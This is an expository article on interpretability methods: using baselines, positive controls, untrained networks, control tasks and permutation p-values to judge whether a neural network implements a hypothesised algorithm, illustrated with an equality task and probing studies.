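# Controls and baselines for judging whether a neural network implements a hypothesised algorithm

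## What it means for a network to match an algorithm

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and sends on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses the resulting procedure, and it is hard to tell what it is from the weights, of which a large model has billions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, therefore propose a procedure in human terms and look for evidence that the network carries it out.

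Psychologists and neuroscientists have long had the same problem with brains. The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. A claim that a network matches an algorithm belongs to the second level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) defend work at this level by arguing that a complete list of weights and activations accounts for everything a network does but still leaves people without understanding. They add that a proposed algorithm has to fit the network's internal workings, or it is a just-so story.

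A claim that a network matches an algorithm relates a representation to a hypothesised algorithm. A representation here is the activations of a chosen layer, or the recordings from a chosen brain area, over a set of inputs. It is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, so 1,000 inputs to a layer of 16 units give a 1,000 × 16 matrix, and each input is a point in a 16-dimensional space. Calling activity a representation in this sense does not imply that it has any effect on the system. Some neuroscientists, as *Representation biases* (2025) explains, use the word more strictly, for activity from which a variable can be reliably decoded and which also affects the system. A hypothesised algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with named intermediate variables, without which it would only be a table of correct answers.

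### The running example

A small task makes the distinctions concrete. The input is four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The answer is True when "*a* equals *b*" has the same truth value as "*c* equals *d*", and False otherwise.

| Input | *a* equals *b* | *c* equals *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | True | True | True |
| A, A, B, C | True | False | False |
| A, B, C, C | False | True | False |
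| A, B, C, D | False | False | True |

The obvious algorithm compares *a* with *b*, compares *c* with *d*, then compares the two results. Its intermediate variables are the results of the first two comparisons, called the left equality and the right equality.

Judgements of this kind have long been studied in animals and infants. Subjects have to match a pair *AA* with a new pair *BB* rather than with a mixed pair. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) reports that in some studies only great apes with language experience or special training succeeded. For neural networks, the objects are usually lists of random numbers. In the version described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each of the four objects is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network receives 16 numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding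 Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on the task and found that it answered perfectly, even for random vectors that were not in its training data.

### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who says that this network matches the three-step algorithm could mean any of four things. The first is that the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm. The second is that the two equalities can be decoded from one of its layers. The third is that this layer has the geometry the algorithm predicts, with inputs close together when their equalities agree. The fourth is that the equalities play the causal role the algorithm gives them, so changing one inside the network changes the answer as it would in the algorithm.

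Researchers can check claims about a network's outputs with a test set alone, but the other claims need other methods. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a representation. A similarity measure scores how closely two representations agree on which inputs are alike. In an intervention, researchers overwrite part of the network's activity and check whether the output changes as it should under the hypothesised algorithm.

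A simplified version of the task shows why none of these claims implies the next. Let each object be either 0 or 1, so that there are 16 possible inputs. The answer is then True exactly when the number of ones is even.

*The right outputs without decodable variables.* A network could add up the four inputs, hold the total in a single hidden unit, and answer True for 0, 2 or 4, which is always correct. But the equalities can't be recovered from that unit, because the inputs 1100 and 1010 both total 2 and *a* equals *b* only in the first. Counting is a different algorithm with the same outputs. Other algorithms can solve the full task too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues considered two others: one computes only the left equality before the final step, and the other only carries the identity of the first object forward and leaves the rest to the end. Both solve the task perfectly, so accuracy could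 not distinguish them from the three-step algorithm. How much outputs reveal about a network's internals also depends on how it was trained. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that linear networks, whose units only take weighted sums, can have similar function with dissimilar internals, or the reverse, but that this mismatch disappears when training penalises large weights.

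*Decodable variables without the predicted geometry.* Suppose a layer has two units that hold the equalities, as 0 or 1, and four that hold the objects themselves, multiplied by ten. A probe reads both equalities without error because each has its own unit. If the layer held only the algorithm's two variables, the squared distance between two inputs would be the number of equalities on which they differ. Instead, the inputs 0000 and 1111 agree on both equalities but lie at a squared distance of 400, while 0000 and 0001 disagree on one and lie at 101. A probe needs only one direction that encodes the variable, however weakly, whereas the geometry depends on everything the layer holds. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the general point that a high decoding score indicates that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation.

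Decodability also depends on the probe. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10, so a linear probe on the raw inputs fails to find the left equality. A probe with a hidden layer finds it because it does the comparison itself. A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlated variable instead. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects which word is present.

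A layer can have the predicted geometry even if the units that produce it don't play the predicted causal role. Suppose a layer stores the two equalities as 0 or 1, along with the total number of ones divided by 100, and the output unit reads only the total. The distances between inputs in this layer follow the equalities almost exactly, but overwriting the equality units with any values leaves the answer unchanged, because nothing downstream reads them.

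Trained networks do contain activity that carries information without affecting the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the objects' activity vectors, but swapping in vectors from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap changed the prediction even though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the activations of language models into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work mostly assumed that a model uses what a probe finds in it.

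To test the causal role, a researcher works out what the algorithm would do if one of its variables had a different value. For the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the left equality is True, the right one is False, and the answer is False. For a second input, (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the left equality is False. If that False replaces the True in the first input, both equalities are False and the answer should become True. The researcher then copies the corresponding activity from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to True. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

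Someone has to specify which part of the activity is the "corresponding" part, the one that stands for the left equality. This specification is called the alignment map, and a causal claim holds only relative to one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a tiny network for the logical function AND whose two hidden units each hold a blend of the two inputs, as if the axes had been turned by 20 degrees. The network's outputs are all correct, but swapping one hidden unit at a time gives wrong answers. If the axes are turned back first, every swap gives the right answer. For the trained equality network, they searched for a suitable rotation and reached an IIA of up to 1.00 in the first layer but only about 0.50, the level of guessing, in the third. Presumably the network has merged the two equalities into the answer by then. Anyone claiming that the network computes the equalities therefore has to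 specify the layer as well as the alignment map.

A perfect causal match implies only two of the other three claims. It implies correct outputs, because replacing activity with an exact copy of itself leaves an ordinary run of the network unchanged. It also implies a kind of decodability, because the alignment map provides a way to read the variable, though perhaps not one that a linear probe would find. But the geometry can still be wrong. If the output of the six-unit layer above depends only on the two equality units, every swap of those units succeeds, even though the distances are as wrong as before. A poor similarity score is therefore weak evidence against a causal claim.

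Any of these claims about a network may hold for only some inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical child who solves the task with one set of shapes but fails with new ones. This suggests that the child's inner state represented sameness only within a limited domain, if at all.

### Lower and upper reference points

Probes, similarity measures and interventions all return a number, and a number on its own says little about whether a claim is true.

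Take the counting network again. In half of the 16 inputs *a* equals *b*, so guessing gets 50%. A probe on the total can do better, because *a* always equals *b* when the total is 0 or 4, and *a* and *b* differ in four of the six inputs with a total of 2. Choosing the likelier option for each total gives 10 right out of 16, or 62.5%. With enough data, this would be significantly above chance, even though the network computes neither equality. The lower reference point should therefore be the score that arises when the claim is false, not the score from guessing. Researchers can get this score by running the same analysis on a system or dataset for which the claim is known to be false, which is called a baseline.

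An upper reference point is the score that a true match would get. It is often below 1 because data are limited, recordings are noisy, or researchers look in the wrong place. In the equality network, a search that could assign each variable only to a block of whole neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.60 in the first layer. On its own, 0.60 looks like a near-failure. The rotation that reached 1.00 suggests that the low score was due to the search, but more flexible alignment maps can also fit networks that do not implement the algorithm.

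A positive control, a system known to carry out the algorithm, supplies this upper point. For the running example, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it works from the differences between *a* and *b* and between *c* and *d*, with four first-layer neurons for each equality. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to pair an input with a source for one swapped equality, and 531,441 combinations when both equalities come from other inputs. The network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. If a new analysis gives this network a score of 0.7, then 0.7 is the score of a true match under that analysis.

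Together, the baseline and the positive control make a score interpretable. An accuracy of 0.70 is close to worthless if the baseline scores 0.68 and the positive control scores 0.99, but it is nearly as good as possible if they score 0.50 and 0.72.

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about missing baselines comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested each voxel for a change in signal between the photograph periods and rest, at a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which was common practice. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster inside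 the fish's brain cavity.

The threshold allows one false positive in a thousand tests, so about eight would occur by chance among 8,064 independent voxels. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, and their false positives tend to cluster and look like active regions. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, and the other limits the probability of any false positive. No voxel was significant under either correction, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. Many studies at the time made no such correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 26% of them had omitted it.

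The salmon is a baseline in the sense above because it is known to have no thoughts about the photographs and goes through the same analysis as a living subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks and finds the problem harder to fix there. The paper compared BERT, a widely used language model, with 100 untrained copies of it, using linear probes that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. A correction for multiple comparisons removes results that are due to luck, but the probes succeed on untrained copies because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives a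 pass through random weights.

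## Choosing and building the baselines

In the BERT experiment, the conclusion depended on the baseline, because the probes beat random guessing but not the untrained copies. A false claim can still get a high score for several reasons, and each baseline rules out one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists many of the options below and asks researchers to report which one they used. A good baseline keeps as much of the real system as possible and removes only the property the claim is about.

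| Rival explanation | Baseline that removes it | Claim it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and the size of the matrices produce the score | Shuffled pairing of inputs between the two systems | The systems agree input by input | They may share only a simple property of the inputs, such as brightness |
| The probe can fit any labels | Shuffled labels | The representation has some relation to the variable | The relation may run through a correlated variable |
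| The variable is already easy to read from the input | Raw inputs, token embeddings or simple features | The network makes the variable easier to read | The architecture may do this without training |
| The architecture is enough | Untrained network | Training raised the score | Training may have done so only by changing the size of the weights |
| The size of the weights is enough | Re-randomised network | The pattern of the learned weights matters | Which layers matter |
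| The rest of the network is enough | One block re-initialised | What this block learned matters | Later layers may fail only because their input has become unfamiliar |
| Any set of axes would do | Random rotation of a layer | Particular units stand for the variable | Whether later layers read those units |
| The score is high before the network can do the task | Partly trained checkpoint | Score and ability rise together | They may rise for separate reasons |
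| Any training would do | Network trained on another task | Training on this task produced the score | The other task may need the same variable |
| The score has nothing to do with solving the task | Network that fails the task | The score goes with success | The failing network may carry out most of the algorithm |

Token embeddings are the vectors a language model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) before any other processing. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training.

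The two shuffles are quick to run but weak baselines. Permuting the rows of one matrix breaks only the link between the two systems. An untrained network easily beats this baseline because it still receives the inputs in the right order, so beating a shuffle never shows that training mattered. Researchers can also shuffle labels, either those used to train the probe, which takes seconds, or those used to train the network itself, which takes a whole training run. Shuffling the network's training labels produces a network that has learned something, but nothing about the task.

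A random rotation is useful only for testing claims about individual units or directions. It mixes all the units of a layer but preserves the Euclidean distances between inputs, and a linear probe can undo it. If someone claims that unit 7 represents the left equality, the rotated layer shows how well the best unit would match that equality if the axes were arbitrary.

The equality network can illustrate the last two rows of the table. A researcher could train the same architecture on a different question about the same 16 numbers, such as whether the first number of *a* is larger than the first number of *c*. If the left equality is just as decodable in that network, training on equality did not produce it. To get a network that fails, the researcher could stop training after so few examples that the network gets new objects wrong.

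Using several baselines together can show why a result is misleading. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018 on a range of saliency methods. Many methods gave nearly the same map after the researchers re-initialised all the weights, and also when they trained the network on shuffled labels, so the maps depended little on what the network had learned. In many cases the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network. This resemblance suggested that the maps were showing edges in the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests with random weights and shuffled labels as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass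 both and still be uninformative.

A comparison with a random network sometimes needs its own baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of networks that model the Earth's weather, compared the input maps of a trained model with those of five randomised models. It also compared the randomised models' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input itself. Suppose the trained and random maps correlate at 0.3. If the maps of two random networks also correlate at 0.3, the shared input probably accounts for the agreement. If they correlate at zero, the agreement between the trained and random maps needs another explanation.

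### Why an untrained network still carries information

A layer with random weights preserves most of the information in its input. If the layer has *k* units whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*k*, then at each unit the weighted sums for two inputs *u* and *v* differ by a random amount whose square averages ‖*u* − *v*‖²/*k*, the squared distance between the inputs divided by *k*. The sum of these squares over all *k* units is ‖*u* − *v*‖² on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/*k*).

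In the simplified equality task, the inputs 0000 and 0001 are a squared distance of 1 apart, and 0000 and 1111 are a squared distance of 4 apart. With 200 random units the typical error is 10%, so the layer keeps the geometry of the inputs almost unchanged, giving squared distances of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the first pair and 3.6 to 4.4 for the second.

With many inputs, some pairs will be unlucky. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, limits the damage for all pairs at once. As *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) states it, for any *n* points and any error ε between 0 and 1 there is a linear map *f* into *k* dimensions such that every pair of points satisfies

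(1 − ε)‖*u* − *v*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*u* − *v*‖²

provided that *k* is at least 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³), a bound due to Dasgupta and Gupta. For 1,000 inputs and an error of 20%, this comes to 1,595 dimensions.

This guarantees only that such a map exists. *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) gives a width at which a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, namely *k* ≥ 4 ln(*n*²/δ) / (ε² − ε³). For 1,000 inputs, an error of 20% and a success probability of 99%, this width is 2,303 units. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs and does not depend on their dimension, so 2,303 units would also be enough for 1,000 images with a million pixels each. The weights do not have to be normally distributed. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) describes constructions that use only random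 plus and minus signs.

The lemma covers the weighted sums but not the non-linear step that follows them. That step is most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU can shrink the difference between two activations but never enlarge it, so inputs that were close together stay close.

The non-linear step can also make new variables decodable. As noted in the previous section, no weighted sum of *a* and *b* gives the left equality when each is 0 or 1. Suppose we add one unit with arbitrary weights, *h* = max(0, 0.1 + 0.7*a* − 0.4*b*), and the probe reads *a*, *b* and *h*.

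| *a* | *b* | *h* | (5 + 11*a* − 5*b* − 20*h*) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weighted sum in the last column is 1 exactly when *a* equals *b*. The numbers 0.1, 0.7 and −0.4 have nothing to do with equality, and almost any others would work as long as the unit is zero for some of the four combinations and positive for the rest. A wide random layer contains many such units, so even untrained it gives a linear probe the kind of non-linear features that a non-linear probe computes in its hidden layer.

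A network's architecture can also make its features useful without training. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Even with random weights, its output at each position depends only on the surrounding patch, so the output preserves the image's layout. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, cite earlier work in which linear combinations of features from a one-layer random convolutional network performed about as well on vision tasks as fully trained networks.

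Many deep networks also have residual, or skip, connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the input is passed on whatever the block does. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found that they could replace the weights of many blocks in trained image networks with new random ones, one block at a time, with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that the skip connection dominates the output of those blocks. More of the blocks mattered on ImageNet, a harder dataset, especially in smaller networks.

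*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests another mechanism for language models. Suppose each input combines only a few of many possible features, as a sentence touches on only a few concepts. Multiplying by random weights changes the direction representing each feature, but each input still contains only a few features. In a toy example, Heap and colleagues mixed three such features into two dimensions and passed 10,000 samples through a small random network. The samples still lay along distinct arms, with fewer points between the arms than before. Random networks may therefore sharpen this structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real language models.

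### Building choices that change the score

Two researchers who both compare their network with "a random network" may get quite different baselines.

Training usually changes the size of a network's weights, and this alone can make a trained network behave differently from an untrained one. A block with a skip connection adds a change to its input. With small random weights the block nearly copies its input, while with large ones the change is much larger than the input. To remove this difference, Heap and colleagues re-randomised the trained network, drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They compared the result with the untrained network in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the initial weights. On several measures, the re-randomised networks came closer to the trained one than the untrained network did, so an untrained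 network can be too easy to beat. Re-randomising does lose the few very large trained weights, which shuffling the entries within each matrix would keep.

Trained embeddings already contain much information about what words mean. Randomising them along with the other weights tests what the whole network learned, while keeping them tests what the later blocks add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept them when probing for the locations of places, which a probe could partly read from the embeddings themselves. Even when the embeddings are randomised, a probe can learn to recognise each word because it still has its own fixed vector. Heap and colleagues therefore added a more drastic control, in which every occurrence of a word gets a new random vector. This control is useful for checking that the analysis can return a chance-level score, but it is too weak as a baseline for what training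 contributes because it also destroys the input.

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts a mean from each unit's activation and divides by a standard deviation. After training, the network uses values stored during training. Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 2, but under random weights its raw activations lie around 0 with a spread of 0.1. Normalisation moves them to around −2.5 with a spread of 0.05, and ReLU then sets nearly all of them to zero. Such units carry almost no information, which makes the baseline artificially low. Recomputing the statistics for each random network on a sample of inputs avoids this. Whether the statistics are recomputed also affects comparisons between untrained networks and brains. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, doesn't have this problem because it computes the mean and spread afresh for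 every input.

When re-initialising a single block, a researcher can restore the random weights it had before training or draw new ones. Zhang and colleagues tried both on a network with three hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits. Drawing new weights for any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but restoring the old weights made much difference only in the first layer. Presumably the rest of the network had adapted during training to weights close to the initial ones. If restoring a block's old weights doesn't lower the score much, the block did not need its training, but it may still be doing something that the network relies on.

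*Number of random networks.* Scores vary from one random network to the next, so a researcher needs several to measure the variation. *GNN-VIEW* used five, Zhong and Andreas ten, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* 100. Additional random networks need no training, only another run of the analysis. Trained networks vary too, so comparing one trained network with 100 random ones supports a claim only about that trained network. To claim that training on the task generally has the effect, a researcher needs several trained networks.

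The researcher has to rerun the full analysis on each random network, including every choice made along the way. A probe fitted to the trained network will fail on a random one because the units don't mean the same thing in both, so its failure doesn't show what a probe fitted to the random network could have found. If the researcher reports the best of 12 layers for the trained network, they must also use the best layer of each random network. Otherwise, even if training had no effect and each layer had only a 5% chance of passing the threshold, at least one of 12 independent layers would pass 46% of the time. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

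### Testing a score against random networks

Suppose that a researcher has one score from the trained network and *B* scores from random networks. A Monte Carlo test turns them into a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the scores of the *B* random networks, so it would be equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking. It would rank first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), which is the smallest possible *p*-value. With five random networks this minimum is 0.17, so no result could be significant at the customary threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. With 20 it is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

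Dropping the ones and using the plain share of random networks that score as high produces too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With *B* = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, their formula gives a false-positive rate of 2/21, or about 9.5% instead of 5%. The plain share can also be exactly zero, which does more harm when there are many tests. In their example, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 random permutations. About 30 genes would get a *p*-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple comparisons would change a zero. Testing thousands of units or features in a network would cause the same problem.

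The formula also applies to shuffled pairings and shuffled labels. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the added one then counts the original, unshuffled data as one of the arrangements. If random shuffles can repeat, the formula is slightly cautious, and it can be very cautious when there are few distinct arrangements.

Here is an invented example. A linear probe for the left equality scores 0.80 on a trained network, where guessing would get 0.50. The researcher refits it on 20 untrained networks and gets these scores:

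0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72, 0.72, 0.73, 0.73, 0.73, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.76, 0.76, 0.77, 0.77, 0.78

None of the untrained networks reaches 0.80, so *p* = 1/21 = 0.048. If the trained network had scored 0.77, three of the untrained networks would have matched or beaten it, and *p* would have been 4/21 = 0.19, even though 0.77 is far above guessing.

The *p*-value is a poor measure of the size of the difference. A trained network that scored 0.99 would also get 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 random networks. The researcher should therefore also report the effect size relative to the random networks. In the example their mean is 0.74 and their standard deviation 0.022, so a score of 0.80 is six percentage points, or about 2.8 standard deviations, above their mean. The same score is 30 points above guessing. If a positive control scored 0.99, the trained network's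 score would be about a quarter of the way from the random networks' mean to the score of a true match.

Both forms of the effect size are useful. Random networks sometimes score so consistently that a lead of half a percentage point amounts to many standard deviations. With enough random networks, such a lead gives a tiny *p*, but it would hardly support the claim that the trained network computes equality. Training changes almost everything in a network to some extent, so the hypothesis that it left the score exactly unchanged is rarely believable.

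Testing many layers separately requires more random networks. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 layers each layer needs a p-value of 0.0042 or lower, which takes at least 239 random networks. Testing 10,000 features this way would take at least 199,999. Using the highest score anywhere in each network as that network's single score leaves one test, so 20 random networks are again enough for a result at the 0.05 level.

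### When the architecture supplies part of the algorithm

A high score on an untrained network, which has so far counted against the claim, may instead mean that the architecture itself carries out part of the algorithm. Subtracting the untrained score would then discount a part that the network does implement.

Zhong and Andreas froze all the internal layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at their random initial weights. They trained only the embeddings, which encode the input, and the final layer, which turns the last activations into an answer. With 1,024 units per layer, these networks reached 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199, looking up a marked item in a long list, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether brackets balance. A fully trained recurrent network (an older architecture) of the same width reached only 53% on the ten-digit sums. The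 attention patterns in the random layers resembled those in fully trained transformers, and the learned embeddings arranged the numbers of the modular task in circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already do these tasks once it has the right encoding of inputs and outputs.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with random weights compute a kernel estimator. This standard statistical method predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on those closest to the new case. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, is also an average weighted by similarity, so the architecture already resembles this method before any training.

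Neither result covers an untrained network used as a baseline, which has ordinary inputs and no learned encoding. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the final layer, which is much like fitting a linear probe to an untrained network, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%, no better than guessing among 199 answers. It was 18% on the lookup task, 27% on the ten-digit sums and 92% on the brackets. The networks with random internal layers must therefore owe much of their accuracy to the learned embeddings. They also need to be wide. With 16 units instead of 1,024, they got only 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained networks of that size got 97%. This capability does not explain a high score on an ordinary baseline, because it exists only in very wide random networks with a learned encoding.

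The objection is stronger for single steps than for whole algorithms. An untrained network that gets the task wrong does not carry out the whole algorithm, so a measure that scores it as highly as the trained network cannot be detecting the whole algorithm. The measure may still be detecting one step correctly, since a random layer does make the left equality available in the example above. Heap and colleagues allow for something similar when they say their method may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

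A high untrained score therefore counts against some claims but not others. If a researcher claims that training produced a representation of equality, an equally high untrained score means that the trained network's score doesn't support the claim. If the claim is only that the layer contains the information, it can be true of both networks, and the untrained score shows that the architecture and the input are enough to put the information there.

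Even for claims about training, the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is a poor summary. A rise from 0.60 to 0.64 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 are both four points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second four-fifths. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because a probe cannot tell whether a network computes the equality and uses it, as the trained one might, or has it only as a by-product of random units, as the untrained one does. Reports should give both scores and, where possible, use a variable that is not easy to read from an untrained network.

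## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested on random networks

Researchers usually start with a probe when they look for an algorithm's variable inside a network. Most of what they know about probes on random networks comes from language research, where the variables are grammatical, such as a verb's tense or a word's part of speech.

### Early results on untrained language networks

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. It applied them to networks that turn a sentence into one vector, including untrained ones. All the networks received the same trained word vectors as input, so in the untrained networks only the layers above were random. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for one recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions.

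| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained network | Network trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been swapped for another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
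| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

Averaging the word vectors, which takes no network, predicts the tense of the main verb almost as well as the trained network does (89.5%). The trained network's lead over guessing is therefore not strong evidence that it works out the main verb's tense. Verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the sentence's most common tense. Conneau and colleagues let no main verb form appear in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe was not simply remembering verbs.

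The swapped-word task is harder to explain, because the untrained network matches the trained one even though averaging barely beats guessing. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to some property of the architecture that they could not identify. The architecture clearly matters, because an untrained convolutional network reached only 78.2% on tense, compared with 87.9% after training on translation. An untrained baseline with a different architecture from the trained network could therefore be much too easy or too hard to beat.

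Training made the network worse at the last task, identifying a word in the sentence. *No Training Required* (2019) also found that random sentence encoders do best on tasks that mostly depend on detecting certain words. A probe might therefore succeed on an untrained network by recognising words and remembering their labels.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this by giving the probe fewer labelled examples to memorise. They probed recurrent networks for part of speech, with 45 possible tags and about 50,000 labelled sentences. With all the labels, a probe on the first layer scored 93.7% on an untrained network and 96.7% on a trained language model. With 1% of the labels, the scores were 74.5% and 94.8%. Giving each word its most frequent tag in that smaller training set scored 81.8%, which is better than the probe on the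 untrained network but worse than the probe on the trained one.

The gap grew from three points to twenty, although neither network had changed. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a network's activations, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. This fits their explanation that, given enough labels, a probe on an untrained network memorises combinations of words and their tags.

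### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might be an adjective everywhere. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

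selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real tags are poor evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any tags for those words.

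Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit such probes, but it left selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. The larger probe also made mistakes that the linear probe mostly avoided, such as tagging "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name, and so made a distinction that was not in ELMo's representation.

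A control task for the equality network could give each ordered pair of shapes a random truth value. With 50 shapes there are 2,500 such pairs, and a probe that learned these labels as well as it learned equality could be memorising pairs. The control works only if pairs from the training set recur in the test set. Memorising pairs doesn't help when every test object is a new random vector, as in the original version of the task.

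Selectivity can also reveal differences between networks that accuracy does not. The table shows the linear probe's results on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained recurrent network given ELMo's trained word vectors. The figures for random tags follow from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
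| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on ELMo's second layer relies on properties that emerged in training, even though it beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real tags. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to get the tags in some other way.

High selectivity doesn't show that training the layer put the property there. The untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6, presumably because the trained word vectors it receives already contain information about parts of speech. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property, which may be true even when training the layer didn't put it there. Researchers need a control task to check whether the probe is memorising and an untrained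 network to check what training added.

The table also shows that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, because the same kind of linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper ranked it best. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

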